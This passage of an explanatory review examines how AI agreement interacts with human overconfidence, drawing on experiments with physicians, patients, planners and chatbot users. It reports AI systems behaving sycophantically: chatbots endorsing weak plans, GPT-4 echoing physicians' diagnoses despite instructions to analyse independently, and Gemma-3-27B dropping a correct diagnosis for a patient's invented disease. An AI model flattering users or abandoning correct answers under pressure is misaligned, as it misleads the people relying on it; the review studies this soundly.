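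Rollwage and colleagues compared more and less confident decisions, so their result would apply to confident people who are usually right as well as to overconfident ones. But ignoring contrary evidence would leave overconfident people with more uncorrected errors. Among 100 answers given with 95% confidence, a well-calibrated person would have 5 wrong, while someone who is right only 70% of the time would have 30 wrong.

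Chatbots that raise some objections may be less helpful to confident people. Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that a few opposing points can outweigh a larger number of supporting ones because the opposing points are more likely to be new to the user. That may depend on the user being unsure enough to consider them. If confident people give such points little weight, an ordinary chatbot that offers both praise and criticism might affect them much like one that offers only praise.

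### Trusting a tool because it agrees

Overconfidence can also distort how people judge an AI tool. People often don't learn for months whether a decision was right, and in the meantime they may judge a tool by how often it agrees with them.

Suppose someone thinks a tool is equally likely to be good (right on 90% of yes-or-no questions) or useless (right on half). If she is right 90% of the time herself, a good tool will agree with her on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and a useless one on 50%. If the tool agrees with her on five separate questions, her belief that it is good should rise from 50% to about 92%.

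If a person is right only 60% of the time, a good tool will agree with her on 58% of questions. Five agreements should then raise her belief in the tool to only about 68%. If she is overconfident and thinks she is right 90% of the time, she will treat the agreements as stronger evidence than they are and trust the tool far too much. An uncertain person who knows she is right 60% of the time will avoid this mistake.

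A sycophantic tool would agree with her all five times, whether she was right or wrong. She would then probably give its next answer more weight too. This calculation shows how overconfidence could lead a careful reasoner to misplace her trust, but not how often that happens.

### Who asks an AI for advice

Uncertain people are more likely to consult an AI. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung studied how people's confidence affects the way they choose and use advice in a perceptual task. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* cites this work as evidence that confident people ask for advice less, and tests the same idea with GPT-4's advice.

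In the first of its two experiments, 200 people planned four events each, such as a dinner party and a staff retreat. They asked for the AI's advice on 81% of the events. People with less confidence in their own planning and more confidence in AI were more likely to ask, and they copied more of the advice. In more than half of the cases where people asked, their finished plan was over 80% similar to the AI's.

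The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice, but in only 15% of those written with it. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because people chose whether to ask for advice. A second experiment therefore assigned advice at random to 300 people and left out three steps from each AI plan. People without advice included 25% of the missing steps and people with advice included 18%, so advice made people more likely to miss the steps that had been removed. Advice still made the plans more complete overall, with 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44%.

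In the second experiment, people who were more confident in their planning included more of the missing steps, with or without advice, so confidence in this task partly reflected real ability. Uncertain people took more from the AI and were less able to fill the gaps in its advice. If an agreeing AI left out a plan's weak points, uncertain people might also be less likely to think of them.

The paper's figures suggest that AI advice slightly raised the confidence of people who started below average and slightly lowered that of people who started above average. People who started with average confidence ended up no more confident with advice than without it, although the paper describes advice as boosting people's confidence in themselves. The pattern fits the idea that an AI's answer reassures uncertain people more than confident ones, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.042). Everyone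 saw the same text, so the advice couldn't have been sycophantic.

### Who overrules an AI

Confident people are also more likely to reject an AI's answer when it contradicts them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 master's students to find the missing panel in visual patterns. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own.

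The AI disagreed with the student in 206 cases. Students switched to its answer 82% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 36% of the time at the highest. The trend remained after the researchers accounted for whether the student and the AI were right, so confident students were less likely to switch even when their answers were no better.

The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 people and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. Cohen and colleagues also caution that resisting advice helps when the advice is wrong. Their accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in only about half of these disagreements, although students had read that it was right about 76% of the time overall. The students were probably overconfident, as they got 37% of the puzzles right alone but rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average. This rating isn't a probability,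 though, so we don't know how overconfident they were.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between people who considered themselves financial experts and people who didn't. The 455 participants each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. When the AI had also advised on every earlier decision, self-perceived experts accepted 38% of these recommendations and everyone else accepted 73%.

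For other participants, the AI had earlier declined to advise on two decisions. Among these participants, self-perceived experts accepted 53% of the final recommendations and everyone else accepted 68%. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall in acceptance among non-experts could easily be due to chance. How expert people thought they were predicted how they responded when the AI declined to advise, but their actual accuracy on the tasks did not.

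The silences seem to have stopped self-perceived experts from losing patience with the AI. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI advised every time. When the AI sometimes stayed silent, acceptance was 61% before the first silence and 67% afterwards. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because self-perceived experts found the AI that sometimes stayed silent less tiring. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of it remains unexplained.

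Both experiments suggest that an AI's disagreement has the least influence on people who feel sure of themselves. A tool that challenges everyone equally may therefore correct uncertain people more than the overconfident people who need correction most. However, people who consider themselves experts are not necessarily overconfident, and refusing the advice was sometimes harmless because the participant had already chosen a good option.

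### How many yeses it takes to stop

If uncertain and confident people both stop checking at the same level of confidence, the same agreement will affect them differently. Suppose several managers consult a series of AI tools about a plan. Each tool judges the plan independently and approves 90% of sound plans and 60% of flawed ones, so each approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Every manager stops checking once she is at least 95% sure the plan is sound.

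| Confidence at the start | After one yes | Yeses needed to reach 95% | Chance that a flawed plan gets that many yeses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 8 | 1.7% |
| 60% | 69% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 93% | 2 | 36% |

When one tool agrees with the manager who starts at 50%, her confidence rises by 10 points, but she needs seven more tools to agree before she stops consulting them. If her plan is flawed, at least one of those seven will almost certainly object. The manager who starts at 90% gains only 3 points from the first tool's agreement and needs just one more tool to agree before she stops. If her plan is flawed, there is a 36% chance that both tools agree and she stops without hearing an objection.

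Stopping early is reasonable for her if she is well calibrated. Of 100 plans that she is 90% sure are sound, 90 are sound, and about 73 of those get two yeses. About 4 of the 10 flawed plans also get two yeses. So when she stops after two yeses, she is right about 95% of the time, which matches her confidence at that point.

Now suppose she is just as confident, but only 60 of her 100 plans are sound. About 49 sound plans and 14 flawed ones get two yeses. She is 95% sure of each of these plans, but nearly a quarter are flawed. The tools were equally informative in both cases, and she updated correctly on their answers. She went wrong by starting out too confident, and two yeses were too few to reveal that.

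A fully sycophantic tool says yes whether or not the manager is right, so its agreement is not evidence. If the uncertain manager takes each yes at face value, eight of them will raise her confidence from 50% to about 96% without justification. The confident manager's confidence will rise by only 5 points before she stops. Agreement would then create more new overconfidence in the uncertain manager, though she would have more time to come across contrary evidence elsewhere. It would mostly keep the confident manager from correcting a mistake she had already made.

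These risks are inferred from arithmetic, and real people may not have a fixed stopping point. Schulz and colleagues' dogmatic participants searched less than others who were equally unsure. But the example of the two managers shows why an experiment that measures only confidence could mislead. After one yes, it would show a larger effect on the uncertain manager, and researchers might conclude that confident people are safe. Counting how many more tools each manager consulted could show that the yes had affected the confident one more.

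### Testing agreement and overconfidence together

None of these experiments both randomly varied whether an AI agreed with people and compared the effect on overconfident and well-calibrated people. Hong and colleagues measured overconfidence but used no AI. In the experiments on event planning and visual puzzles, the AI's answers did not depend on what people thought. Wolczynski and colleagues varied whether the AI stayed silent, and measured how much expertise people felt they had.

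Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment comes closer, because it recorded how sure students were of their beliefs before they used either chatbot. Only the less sycophantic chatbot moved wrong beliefs towards the truth, as expected if agreement makes people less likely to correct their errors. But with only 24 students, the experiment was very unlikely to show whether those who were very sure of a wrong belief responded differently from those who were only slightly sure.

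A direct test would need questions with known answers, a confidence rating before the AI replies, and random assignment to an agreeing AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Batista and Griffiths's number game met most of these conditions. A new experiment could also let people open other sources and count how many they used.

The researchers would also have to measure overconfidence on a separate set of questions. Someone who happens to do badly on a few questions will look overconfident on them and will probably do better on the next few, whether or not an AI agrees with her. If the researchers used the same questions to measure overconfidence and as the baseline for the AI's effect, they could mistake this improvement for an effect of the AI.

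## When the tool agrees with a first diagnosis

Medical studies offer some of the most direct evidence on agreement, because doctors often record a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice and many cases have a known answer. Health Education England, a training body for the National Health Service, warns in its guidance of "inappropriate reassurance" when clinicians accept AI information uncritically because it matches their intuition. How much reassurance is appropriate depends partly on whether the tool had the doctor's diagnosis when it answered.

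### What a second opinion loses

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two diagnoses and is right 70% of the time. A tool is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers. In 100 cases, they are both right in 56 and both wrong in 6, so when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time.

Now suppose the tool sees her diagnosis first. It repeats her answer in half of the cases, whatever the symptoms, and judges the rest as before. She and the tool are now both right in 63 cases and both wrong in 18, so a diagnosis they agree on is right only 78% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the tool's agreement falls from 4 (0.8 / 0.2) to 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). Its disagreement is as informative as before but half as common, so the tool disagrees with 12 of her 30 errors instead of 24.

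If the doctor knows about the copying, she can discount the agreement, but she still loses the 12 warnings. If she doesn't know, she will also be about 90% sure of diagnoses that are right 78% of the time.

### Physicians working with GPT-4

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing whether it came from a physician or an AI. The percentages below are average marks, not shares of correct diagnoses.

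The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians could use the AI from the start. In the other, 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and commented on both. The physician could then revise their answers.

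Physicians in the second group scored 75% with their first answers and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on the part of the paper. The study had no separate group without AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% could have come from a second look at the case.

The AI had instructions to finish its own analysis before it considered the physician's answers, but a researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that it didn't seem to be doing so. The team compared 29 cases in which the AI had seen the physician's answers with 29 in which it had not, matched by patient. They counted how often all three of the physician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the answers and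 3% (one case) when it had not. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases when the AI had seen the answers and 24% when it had not.

Everett and colleagues hadn't planned this check, but a gap of 45 percentage points is hard to explain by chance, even with only 58 cases. The AI's list clearly depended on what the physician had written, though it is less clear that this made the list worse. The AI offered five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two. Some of those three may also have been good ideas that the AI would otherwise have missed. The researchers report only complete overlap, which doesn't show whether the AI dropped a correct diagnosis for a physician's wrong one.

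The second opinion was still useful on balance. Marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. On this part of the test, however, physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it second. The AI's loss of independence may explain some of that gap, because an AI that repeats a physician's ideas offers fewer new ones. Physicians may also follow an AI more readily before they have committed to an answer, which would have helped them here because the AI scored higher than they did.

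Nearly all the physicians (96% to 97%) said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Those in the second group may have taken their own ideas, repeated by the AI, as independent support. The researchers didn't compare confidence with accuracy, so we don't know how much of the increase was justified.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but later work suggests that newer models have the same problem. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests nine models on patients who tell the AI what they think they have. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B started with the correct diagnosis, then within one turn replaced it with "Vorliera syndrome", an invented disease that the patient believed they had. One example doesn't show how often this happens. Ignoring people's views altogether would not be ideal either, because human input may also correct an AI's initial error, as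 *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) points out.

### Reassurance in intensive care

An AI can also reassure doctors without having seen their plan. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians in advanced training to think aloud about four difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician had AI information on three of the four cases. This information drew on the records of similar past patients and could include predicted risks, the treatments other doctors had chosen or a direct recommendation.

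Physicians usually agreed with the AI because it matched an assessment or plan they already had. The researchers call this "confirmation", and many kinds of information produced it. One physician had decided not to give fluids, saw that most doctors had done the same with similar patients, and spoke of "a little reassurance". Another planned to try fluids before drugs that raise blood pressure, and became more confident when the AI predicted that the patient wouldn't need those drugs.

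Some physicians were reassured even when the AI showed no difference between treatments. For one patient, the choice of blood-pressure drug had no significant effect on predicted deaths. A physician took this to mean that any of the drugs would have been fine, and could stay with the usual choice.

These pieces of information differ in how strongly they support a plan. What most doctors did is good evidence only if most of them were right, and guidelines for sepsis leave many treatment decisions open. Failing to find a difference between two drugs does not prove that they work equally well, particularly for an unusual patient. Yet physicians described feeling much the same reassurance in each case.

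The AI also made some physicians reconsider. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw an AI display that mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI for that case. Another physician planned to stop fluids and give diuretics, noticed that almost nobody had done this with similar patients, and looked for other options. Physicians also rejected the AI's plans very often.

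This was a qualitative study, so it shows what can reassure a physician but not how often that happens or how much confidence rises. Sivaraman and colleagues counted agreement as confirmation only if the AI seemed to have affected the physician's thinking. They excluded the many times physicians agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced them, although people don't always know what has influenced them. The cases had no agreed right answer, so the study can't distinguish deserved from false reassurance.

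### Confirmed and contradicted self-diagnoses

*What's the Difference?* measured reassurance in an experiment on self-diagnosis, though with laypeople. Its 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted recommendation, presented as an AI's, that named a diagnosis and gave a short explanation. The recommendation agreed with them in a random half of the cases and contradicted them in the other half. After hearing it, they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

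| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to choose again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The recommendation came in either a human-like or a machine-like voice, which made no significant difference to any of these results.

The paper attributes the uneven change in confidence to confirmation bias. It argues that someone who treated agreement and contradiction equally would lose about as much confidence after one as she gained after the other. But this doesn't follow when people can switch diagnoses. Suppose a participant is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives each of the other two 20%. She believes the AI is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong option. If it agrees with her, she should become 88% sure. If it names another diagnosis, she should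 switch to that one and be 54% sure of it. Without any bias, her confidence rises by 28 points after agreement and falls by only 6 after contradiction.

People who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it provide better evidence of bias. Someone who starts out 80% sure should gain 15 points of confidence if the AI agrees. If it disagrees, she should keep her diagnosis but lose about 21 points, dropping to about 59%. In the experiment, people who kept their diagnosis lost less than half as much confidence as people gained when the AI agreed. Even this isn't conclusive, because the people who held firm may have trusted the AI least.

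The difference in decision time may not reflect carelessness, since people who have no reason to change their answer can select it again quickly. A few very long pauses, probably from distraction, also inflated the average times. A statistical model that allowed for this skew estimated them at 2.6 and 4.7 seconds. Participants had nothing further to consult, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement would have stopped them from checking.

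Because the AI agreed at random, its agreement was no evidence about the illness and didn't justify the rise in confidence, although participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so we don't know how many participants became more confident in a wrong one.

### Experts and matching advice

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied errors that experts and an AI had in common. They asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. These estimates, including the mistaken ones, came from a real AI that had no access to the experts' first estimates.

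The researchers analysed cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than 5 percentage points. When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's first one and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the expert's first estimate. When the AI's estimate was more than 15 points away from the expert's, the AI's had a weight of 0.43 and the expert's 0.47. Experts therefore seem to have relied more on the AI when its error was similar to theirs.

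However, the two sets of cases differed in other ways. The AI had to be wrong in the first set but could be right in the second. Selecting cases with a wrong final estimate also removed those in which experts had corrected themselves. And when two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell which one an expert followed. Half of the judgements had a 10-second timer, which Rosbach and colleagues expected to strengthen the effect of agreement. Experts under time pressure relied more on the AI overall, but whether it agreed with them mattered less.

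Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that mental health practitioners trusted an AI's triage recommendation more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their own judgement. According to *What's the Difference?*, professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis of a written case and then saw a mock recommendation. The study compared matching advice with conflicting advice, regardless of which was right, and a skilled psychologist has some reason to trust a tool that agrees with her.

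Other studies recorded whether the AI was right, but their results don't separate cases where it agreed with the reader from cases where it contradicted them. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, included eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flagged as abnormal. Readers made the same mistake 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with the false flag. Some may have abandoned a correct reading because the AI contradicted it, while others may have made the mistake themselves and failed to catch it because the AI agreed.

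*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners diagnosing skin lesions, has the same problem. After wrong AI advice, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points while confidence rose by 5.7 points. The confidence figure averages doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice with doctors whose mistake the AI confirmed.

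Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, likewise found that 21 clinicians were about as confident when an AI's suggestion was wrong as when it was right. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of their four decisions right, and fully trained clinicians got four of six right. These numbers are too small to establish a difference between the groups. The clinicians also gave no diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion.

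### Wrong together

In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes three errors that doctors can make with an AI:

- **True conflict:** the doctor is wrong and rejects the AI's correct advice.
- **False conflict:** the doctor is right but changes to the AI's wrong diagnosis.
- **False confirmation:** the doctor is wrong, and the AI's wrong advice supports the mistake.

In a reply to Rosenbacke and colleagues, another team adds the case of a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis even though the AI agrees with it. This happened in 3.9% of cases in that team's data.

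False confirmation is probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because the doctor sees no disagreement that might prompt another test. It can also be common. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors.

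Common measures of how well people use AI advice leave out cases where the person and the AI are both wrong. They count how often people who are wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who are right resist wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used such measures in a study of 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper gives no rate for cases where both were wrong, but its other counts imply the figures in this table.

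| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (99%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

None of the 44 answers in the last row ended up correct. They account for about a third of the 128 final errors, half of Rosenbacke's figure. More errors (61) came from physicians who didn't adopt the AI's correct answer. Even a third may overstate the share due to false confirmation, because the AI may have contradicted some physicians by picking a different wrong option.

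This AI hadn't seen the physicians' answers, but it tended to be wrong in the same cases. It was wrong in 20% of the cases that physicians got wrong and 9% of those they got right, presumably because some questions were hard for both. If their errors had been unrelated, they would both have been wrong in about 27 cases instead of 44.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much copying would reduce the AI's benefit. Suppose the AI had repeated the physician's first answer half of the time, and physicians had responded to agreement and disagreement as they did in the study. They would have corrected about 55 fewer wrong answers and kept about 8 correct answers that they gave up in the study. Final accuracy would have been about 76%, up from the 71% physicians achieved alone, but this gain is less than half of the actual one. An AI can therefore lose much of its value as a second opinion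 and still appear to help, which may have happened in Everett and colleagues' trial.

Researchers sometimes count false confirmation separately, as in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, which classifies the errors of doctors treating lung cancer. But a count alone can't show how much harm the agreement did. Chanda and colleagues had no group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without seeing the AI's, so we don't know how many of those 44 errors, if any, physicians would have corrected on a second look.

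## Do warnings or built-in disagreement help?

Someone who knew how often a chatbot approves of bad plans could judge how much its approval means. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who merely allowed for sycophancy were much safer than users who trusted the chatbot. Warnings and training are meant to give real users some of that knowledge. Other remedies add an objection to the chatbot's reply, or reword the user's question so that it contains no opinion for the chatbot to agree with.

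### Can people tell when a chatbot sides with them?

Some users have devised their own tests for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users described giving the same prompt to several chatbots, pretending to be someone else, and checking whether answers changed with the wording of the question. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported them all.

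Proposing weak ideas to an AI tool is a particularly good test for sycophancy, because it shows how the tool responds to bad plans. But people who run such tests are already suspicious, and people who never notice sycophancy don't post about it. In Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, most students didn't mention sycophancy.

People's ratings of chatbots don't seem to reveal the problem either. In an experiment Naveed and Fain reported in November 2026, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that also gave feedback on emails. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants gave their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion, then rated the AI. The researchers also tested the four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user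 who repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer.

| | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that strengthened the person's opinion | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions that lowered the person's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

People rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. For trust, they gave it 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra flattery didn't make a chatbot more attractive.

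These ratings don't show that people were unable to detect sycophancy, because Naveed and Fain did not ask whether participants had noticed the AI siding with them, and the proposals had no correct answers for it to abandon. The objective version was also instructed to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its independence. Still, a developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the version that held on to correct answers.

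Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. It fell more often after discussions with the objective or strongly sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, although the overall difference in how often it fell across the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). The results therefore don't show a simple relationship between agreement and confidence.

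### Warning labels and training

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether telling people about sycophancy protects them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some participants saw no label, while others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to that warning that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

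The basic label had no detectable effect. Both explicit warnings made people see the chatbot as 0.11 standard deviations less objective and trust it slightly less. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.09 with the longer one, but neither change was statistically significant. Their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed.

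The contrast in the paper's title is less certain than it sounds, because the estimated effects on perceived objectivity and on feeling in the right are almost the same size. The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth detecting, and the margins of error for feeling in the right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings may have had a small benefit. All participants used the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much its agreement influenced them or how much of that influence a label could have removed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one other test, by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

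Some people even trust an AI more because of its disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) quotes a respondent who became more confident in an AI's information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

Warnings would probably help uncertain people more than overconfident ones, even if everyone believed them. Suppose a fully sycophantic tool raises one manager's confidence in her plan from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93%. If both then learn that it approves every plan, they should return to 50% and 90%. If half of the first manager's plans and 60% of the second's are sound, the first is now well calibrated, but the second is still 30 points overconfident. The warning might at least stop her from counting the tool's approval as a check. This is an inference, because the label experiment did not compare uncertain and overconfident people.

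Training can teach people prompting habits meant to counter sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank options in survival scenarios, first alone and then again after discussing them with GPT-4o. Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 32 people learned to leave their assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the other 28 learned general prompting tips.

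The specific training made GPT-4o less likely to repeat a participant's wrong choice at the same place in the ranking, but it did not significantly reduce how often wrong choices reappeared anywhere in its advice. People's final rankings became no more accurate, though with only 60 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a short school workshop improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task two days later. But the researchers compared existing groups at one school, so the groups may have differed beforehand.

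### A panel of AIs with one dissenter

If people can't reliably discount agreement, they might do better with advice that includes some disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* studied this with 348 people in Japan, each of whom made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again.

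Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They then read predictions from one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation written by GPT-4o, and could change their answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in 35 of the 50 cases. None of the AIs took the participant's prediction into account, so their agreement was not sycophantic.

The table shows the results for panels of three, with the range across the three subjects.

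| | All three agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in confidence | +0.40 to +0.51 | −0.21 to −0.23 |
| Changed a wrong answer when the majority was right | 54% to 90% | 31% to 46% |
| Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% to 42% | 60% to 75% |
| Final accuracy when the participant had first disagreed with the majority | 53% to 57% | 47% to 51% |

A dissenting AI on a panel made people less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong, so they kept more of their own answers, both correct and incorrect. When people had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were no more accurate after a divided panel than after a unanimous one. Their estimated accuracy was slightly lower after the divided panel.

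Even when people saw two AIs disagree with a third, their accuracy still rose afterwards on all three subjects. Overall, people with three AIs did better than people with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and speed dating (a median of 68% against 64%), with no significant difference on reoffending. People with five AIs did not do significantly better than people with one on any subject.

The effect of a single dissenting AI also depended on the size of the panel. When four AIs agreed and a fifth did not, participants' confidence didn't change significantly. A three-to-two split lowered confidence on income and reoffending but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Some participants said that disagreement confused them.

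The researchers did not decide when the AIs would disagree. The models probably disagreed more often on difficult cases, so people may have been right to be less confident when they did. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70%. These AIs had learned from the same data, so their unanimity was probably weaker evidence than in this example, but people still had good reason to treat it as stronger evidence than a split.

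A panel of chatbots could mislead users if the chatbots know their opinion. If the furniture manager tells three sycophantic chatbots that her warehouse plan is sound, all three may approve it because she said so. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the plan is sound, but it might reassure her more than a single approval. People who compare several chatbots, as some of Noshin and colleagues' Reddit users do, have the same problem if they reveal their view to each one.

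### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A simpler way to guarantee disagreement is to instruct an AI to object. Groups have long done this by asking one member to play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared this role with sincere dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) studied whether genuine and contrived dissent reduce one-sided searches for information.

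A sincere adviser objects when she thinks a plan is bad, so the fact that she objects is informative. The example tool that rejected flawed plans four times as often as sound ones gave sincere dissent in this sense. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so only the content of the objection should change the decision-maker's confidence. If the devil's advocate points out the contract that ends in June, that matters regardless of who says it. If a competent devil's advocate can find only trivial problems, the decision-maker has some reason to become more confident.

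In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had a language model play devil's advocate in groups making decisions with AI help. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with junior members. One junior member felt less isolated because someone else had also disagreed. Another thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI if the decision would be the same either way. These are individual comments, but they show that disagreement can help someone speak up without changing the decision, and that dealing with it takes effort.

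Making people less confident doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. If an AI's objections lower everyone's confidence from 80% to 70%, people who are right 70% of the time become well calibrated, but people who are right 80% of the time become underconfident. Neither group has learned which of its answers are wrong, because that would require the objections to lower confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots did make people less certain, but their study can't test for this effect because political questions have no correct answers.

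Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, report a trade-off between confidence and competence when people reason about moral questions with AI, and recommend "calibrated friction" over unconditional agreement. Calibrating objections to the evidence makes sense, but calibrating them to the user is harder. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, unsure students gave way to a disagreeing AI much more often than confident ones did. The same objections could therefore unsettle uncertain people who are right and have little effect on overconfident people who are wrong.

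Overconfident people may also dismiss a devil's advocate more easily, because they know it would have objected to anything. A tool that approves some plans and rejects others, and has a record of being right, would be harder to dismiss. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described here compared how overconfident people respond to the two kinds of objection.

### Asking without revealing a view

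In Batista and Griffiths's number game, people found the rule most often when the examples they saw did not depend on their guess. Users can apply the same principle to a chatbot's advice by not telling it their opinion, because it cannot side with an opinion it doesn't know.

*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether the wording of a message affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements with the same content. They sent both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other AI models graded the replies. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy on the grading scale than replies to questions, which showed almost none.

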